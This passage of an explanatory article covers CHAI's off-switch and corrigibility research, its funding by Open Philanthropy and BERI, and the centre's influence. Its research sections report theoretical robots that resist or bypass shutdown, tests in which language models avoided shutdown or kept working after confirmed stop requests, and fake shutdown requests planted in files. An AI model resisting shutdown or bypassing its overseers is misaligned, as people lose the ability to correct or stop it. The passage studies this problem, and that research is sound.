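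These failures violate all four conditions that Carey took from Soares and colleagues. A corrigible system should have a reason to shut down when told to, and no reason to prevent the order, trigger it, or build other systems that would disobey it. Carey recommended a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that could override everything else. The rest of the system would need to have no reason to remove the module and a slight reason to keep it. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL.

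### CHAI's reply

CHAI accepted the objection. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which the centre counts as its own work, cites Carey for the point that a system may resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly. In the progress report that September, Russell and his staff called the off-switch game a "partial solution". They conceded that a robot with a misspecified prior, meaning wrong starting beliefs, could mistakenly conclude that it knew human preferences perfectly and then resist shutdown, like the robot in the last row of the table above.

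They still thought the paper had made progress, partly because it lets researchers say exactly which assumptions hold and which fail. Drawing on the paper on obedience, they also warned that if robots that sometimes disobey perform better, economic pressure will tend to produce systems that sometimes ignore their users.

By 2020, both sides accepted the theorem and its limits. The central question is whether designers can trust the robot's prior and its model of the human. If they can, the robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to accept shutdown without any special code. Otherwise, they need a switch that works even when the robot's beliefs are wrong. CHAI's two papers show that uncertainty can make a robot somewhat corrigible, but not that it makes the robot corrigible enough to protect people from a serious design mistake.

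### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from CHAI, drops this assumption and finds that the robot may bypass her even if its prior is correct and she is perfectly rational.

In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has some code for the job, written for either the older version or the newer one, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

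| | Code for the older version | Code for the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks first, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the robot instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the human follows the same policy and the average payoff rises to 7/4. The robot then acts without asking half the time, although it and the human want the same thing and neither has made a mistake.

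Garber and colleagues proved that a robot can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, obvious ways to make the robot defer more can have the opposite effect. In a variant of the game with three versions of the operating system, telling the human exactly which one she has makes the robot ask her less often. Letting the robot send her more messages can do the same. Measured by the game's payoffs, the human benefits when the robot bypasses her, but Garber and colleagues warned that these payoffs may not capture everything she cares about.

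The robot's model of the human can also fail in a less obvious way than Carey's sign error. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved a limit on how much an IRL robot like the one in their block-building example can learn from an action that would also suit someone with a different goal. The limit holds no matter how rational the human is.

Other researchers have tried to rely less on the robot's beliefs about what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to a machine already trying to do what a human wants, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. It gives a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing the modified goal shuts down when commanded and neither prevents nor causes the command. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a small set of utilities, or measures of value, that guarantee corrigibility in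 an adapted version of Garber's game.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the danger is as great as this work implies. A request to shut down is a warning that something may be badly wrong, and a machine that cares about human preferences should take it seriously. Thorstad treats CIRL as one standard way of making this point. Expecting a machine to cause a catastrophe after people have urgently told it to stop means assuming that it is badly confused about what they want or hardly cares. Carey's faulty robot is confused in this way. Thorstad objects that researchers have not shown that future systems are likely to be so badly wrong, and that making mistakes about human wishes is very different from ignoring them.

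### How present-day models respond

Tests of language models give some evidence about how AI systems respond to shutdown, but they don't test the theorem directly because, unlike the robot in the off-switch game, these models don't explicitly calculate the probability of each thing a person might want.

In a study that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown about nine times in ten. Telling them to allow shutdown almost eliminated the behaviour in two of them, but not in the third. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated it entirely in three leading models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. Thorstad concludes that people should make shutdown requests clearly and give reasons, but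 that the study provides little evidence about situations in which resistance would be disastrous.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted requests to stop into recordings of seven recent models' tasks and developers' conversations, and gave the models a way to check that a request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply about 1% to 4% of the time, depending on the type of task. Some carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine, often to finish their work.

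When Biyani and colleagues took away the means of checking, most of the models complied less often. The researchers also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models had to read. The models that were best at obeying real requests tended to be the easiest to stop with fake ones.

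## Whether a university centre was the right place for this research

In 2016 Open Philanthropy put about half of its AI grant money into CHAI, a new centre at Berkeley, though it could have expanded groups outside universities instead. One such group was MIRI, run by Soares, whose work on corrigibility CHAI tried to improve on. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, counted roughly $11 million in AI grants that year in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, of which CHAI received $5.56 million and MIRI $500,000. He wrote that one aim was to make more room for technical safety research in academia. He did not think the grants had had any tangible effect yet.

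### The case for Berkeley

Open Philanthropy expected a centre to make it much easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety and discuss it, and hoped some would then make a career of it. People who already worked on the subject might get more time for it. A well-funded centre at a major university would also help establish safety research as a normal part of machine learning and AI.

Open Philanthropy was studying how philanthropists had built new fields, and had the impression that the successful ones very often funded new academic centres. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since philanthropists whose fields never took off may have funded centres too. The grant was also a bet on Russell. Open Philanthropy knew of no other mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI.

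CHAI shared the aim of winning over the mainstream. "Solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored", Russell wrote in 2020, and he did not want the centre's ideas to stay within "a relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". CHAI therefore sent most of its papers to the most selective general conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics. It also chose to be based in Berkeley's main AI laboratory, where its students worked alongside people with other interests. Russell believed that the papers had helped to make safety a respectable subject. Acceptance at these conferences shows that outside experts thought the work was sound, but they may not have shared the concerns that motivated it.

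### Work that academics would not do

In December 2017 a private donor reviewed the year's safety research to decide where to give, and made a case for independent groups. The donor thought academics were unlikely to produce MIRI's kind of mathematics, such as its work on how a machine can reason about itself. The work was abstract and had few immediate uses, so it appealed mainly to people who already believed in MIRI's long-term vision. Few people outside MIRI would do it, even among those worried about AI. If that is right, money given to MIRI funds research that would not otherwise exist, while some of the money given to a university may fund research that would have happened anyway.

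The same donor pointed out a drawback of MIRI's independence. When asked for its main achievements of 2017, MIRI named several posts on an online research forum. The donor declined to credit these until someone wrote them up as papers, because outsiders would otherwise struggle to judge them. MIRI could have replied that academic publishing is slow and that MIRI existed partly to do what universities cannot. But the donor also thought that progress depended on persuading AI researchers, mostly by publishing good technical work, which was CHAI's strategy.

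Critch worked on one of his results at both institutions. It concerns two computer programs that can read each other's code and must decide whether to cooperate. Each will cooperate if it knows that the other will, but the other needs to know the same thing, which creates an endless regress. Researchers at MIRI conjectured that programs with limited computing power could still settle on cooperation, but had trouble proving it rigorously enough for peer review. Critch first worked out a formal version at MIRI, then took it through peer review at CHAI, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019. The idea might never have arisen if only universities had worked in the field, and the proof might have taken longer to reach logicians if Critch had not moved to CHAI.

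Open Philanthropy funded both CHAI and MIRI. It says that in 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, slightly more than CHAI's launch grant provided annually.

### What Berkeley found hard to buy

Universities are also slow to hire people for small jobs, and Critch created BERI to get round this. Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017) describes BERI's first grant, which came from a fund that pools individual donations. Critch had asked for $50,000. The fund gave $14,838, which was all it had, and other donors supplied the rest. The fund's manager expected an organisation outside any university to help several research groups at once and to act faster than a university could.

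BERI soon began helping CHAI. The centre organised its May 2017 workshop at short notice and needed help outside office hours, when Berkeley's staff were unavailable, so BERI hired an event coordinator. BERI also lent CHAI a web developer. Until then Milli had maintained the website, which she had built. She said the developer usually finished a job the same day, much faster than she had, and left her more time to study AI.

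In its 2017 grant proposal, BERI asked Open Philanthropy for $403,890 to cover a year and a half, with $162,490 for its own core staff and $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI. BERI's first priority was a machine learning engineer, who would prepare CHAI's software for public release, reproduce other researchers' results and turn theoretical algorithms into working programs. BERI argued that young academics have little reason to do such work because their careers depend on papers, but that it might help a contractor get a job in industry. BERI also proposed hiring a Python developer, an illustrator, somebody to typeset papers and a generalist for odd jobs such as finding ergonomic desks. It planned to try people out, typically for two months, before giving them any large projects. It offered to expand further for another $245,810.

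In July 2017, Open Philanthropy granted $403,890 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The funder explained in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* that academic institutions often seem to have difficulty spending money flexibly on technical and administrative help. Less than a year after launching a university centre, Open Philanthropy was therefore paying an outside body to do what the university could not easily do.

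It is difficult to say how much research time this saved. The examples come from BERI's own request for money, including the testimonials, and BERI intended to show measurements such as hours saved only to its funders. Still, those funders had seen more than the public, and they kept paying:

- **January 2019:** $250,000 for machine learning engineers. According to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, published by a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's advice, conversations with professors and students had suggested that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support.
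- **February 2022:** $1,126,160 for a computing cluster and a part-time administrator to help run it, as Good Ventures also records.
- **A later grant for interns:** Open Philanthropy first announced $500,000 over two years for stipends, software and computing. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, an entry on a site that collects grant records, gives $1,050,000 after an update in May 2025.

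Other university groups adopted the arrangement. Open Philanthropy has made smaller grants to BERI to support Dragan's laboratory at Berkeley and a research group led by Hadfield-Menell. In September 2026 CHAI listed three staff members, one of whom, Russell's assistant, was a BERI employee. The practical objection to universities was fair, but donors could get round it by funding a second organisation.

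### A forecast without a published result

In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that, two years later, CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field, in the view of at least one of the funder's technical advisers. The launch grant covered only about half of that spending, so CHAI could reach it only if Russell raised a good deal of money elsewhere.

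The forecast came due in August 2018, but Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the result. Its *Internal Forecasts* explains that the funder began recording such numbers so that it could check them later. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reviewed the funder's forecasts as a group. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 forecasts and marked 743 as true or false, and another 487 were overdue for scoring. Prieto gave overall totals and a few sample forecasts, none about CHAI.

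Even a published score of "true" would have been modest evidence, because the person who makes a forecast usually scores it too. Prieto warned that staff might unintentionally settle doubtful cases in their own favour. "Reasonably good reputation" leaves much room for doubt, particularly when a single adviser's opinion is enough.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 suggestions for individual donors contain the closest thing to a public check on CHAI's reputation. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at the funder, wrote there that he saw "some evidence" that CHAI was helping the technical safety field to grow. The organisers of NIPS, the big machine learning conference, had chosen Inverse Reward Design for an oral presentation, and Dewey knew of no safety paper that mainstream academics had received better. CHAI's researchers had also reported that many applicants to Berkeley's doctoral programme in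 AI mentioned safety as a possible focus.

The conference's decision is better evidence than what applicants wrote, because the people who made it had no stake in CHAI. Applicants may write what they expect professors to like, and several of CHAI's professors sat on the admissions committee. Interest in AI safety was rising everywhere that year anyway, and the donor who reviewed the field found it hard to say who deserved the credit.

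That donor's assessment of CHAI was brief and friendly. The donor thought the research was good and the team promising, but that the papers on shutdown and obedience had not shown that machines would be corrigible enough. CHAI apparently had enough money for the time being, so the donor gave mainly to MIRI and to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small group that studies several kinds of disaster. The donor also urged CHAI to update its website more often, months after BERI's developer had taken it over. The donor disclosed having personal friends at both CHAI and MIRI, which may have made the assessment more favourable.

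Dewey, however, did list CHAI as a place to give. He advised people to donate through its collaboration with BERI, or to contact the centre directly about large donations. The two opinions are compatible if CHAI had enough money in its university accounts but could still use money that was easier to spend.

### Growth after 2017

By September 2020 CHAI had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 25 doctoral students and a staff of 5. In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a five-year grant, which totals $11,955,246 after an update in April 2024. That is about $2.4 million a year, more than the annual spending forecast in 2016, but the grant came too late to show whether CHAI had reached the forecast level by 2018.

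The renewal shows that the funder was satisfied, but the funder was judging its own earlier grant. Other endorsements add less than they appear to, because most of the favourable opinions from donors come from a handful of people who knew one another. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recommended CHAI in *Center for Human-Compatible AI* partly because the centre could give a controversial subject academic legitimacy. However, Founders Pledge drew on Open Philanthropy's research and deferred to Dewey on the quality of the technical work. Nick Beckstead managed the fund that gave BERI its first grant and later investigated CHAI's renewal for Open Philanthropy.

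The careers of former students are evidence from outside that circle. By 2020 Hadfield-Menell had accepted a professorship at MIT and Fisac had one at Princeton, while Shah was going to DeepMind as a research scientist. Dorsa Sadigh, who had collaborated with Dragan as a doctoral student, was an assistant professor at Stanford. According to Russell, four more students finished in the year to May 2023. One of them, Andrea Bajcsy, became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and Gleave went to FAR.AI, a safety research company he had founded.

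The centre's influence on this varied from person to person. Hadfield-Menell and Fisac were already at Berkeley and interested in the subject before CHAI opened, and Sadigh came from another professor's laboratory and graduated in 2017. All three might have done much the same work with the same professors without the centre. Shah, who changed fields to join CHAI, is a better example of what Open Philanthropy had hoped for. Russell also chose whom to include in his 2020 list, so we can't tell from it how many students moved away from safety research. Measuring the centre's own effect would require comparing its students with similar ones elsewhere, which nobody appears to have done.

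Unlike MIRI, however, a university can train people whom other universities will hire as professors. As far as CHAI knew in 2020, Hadfield-Menell was the first person to get a faculty job at a major university after giving a job talk about the risks of misaligned AI. He and the others can now supervise their own students. This supports the funder's argument about academic standing more directly than the number of papers or staff does.

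CHAI continued to grow for some years. Its students published 32 papers in the year to May 2023, and more than 200 people came to its workshop that June. In October 2022 it held its first government-funded workshop, on provably safe and beneficial AI, with support from the National Science Foundation.

The centre's present size is harder to establish because parts of the web page listing its members are years old. In September 2026 the page listed 10 faculty, 6 researchers and 7 research fellows besides the 3 staff. All eight founding professors except Halpern were still listed. But according to one entry, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo "will be joining" Princeton in July 2018, so the donor's complaint about the website still applies.

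Russell remains prominent. When OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 because tests had found it deceptive, he told a reporter, "I think it's about time", according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. A Ukrainian account of the same interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), adds that he regretted starting to use the term "alignment" in 2014, because people had taken it to mean that machines must know exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable.

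CHAI has had more success in getting mainstream AI researchers to take safety seriously than in changing how they build AI. In 2020 Russell thought most researchers would keep giving machines fixed objectives until somebody showed that his alternative worked better in practice. The first large demonstration, the Minecraft assistant, came five years later.
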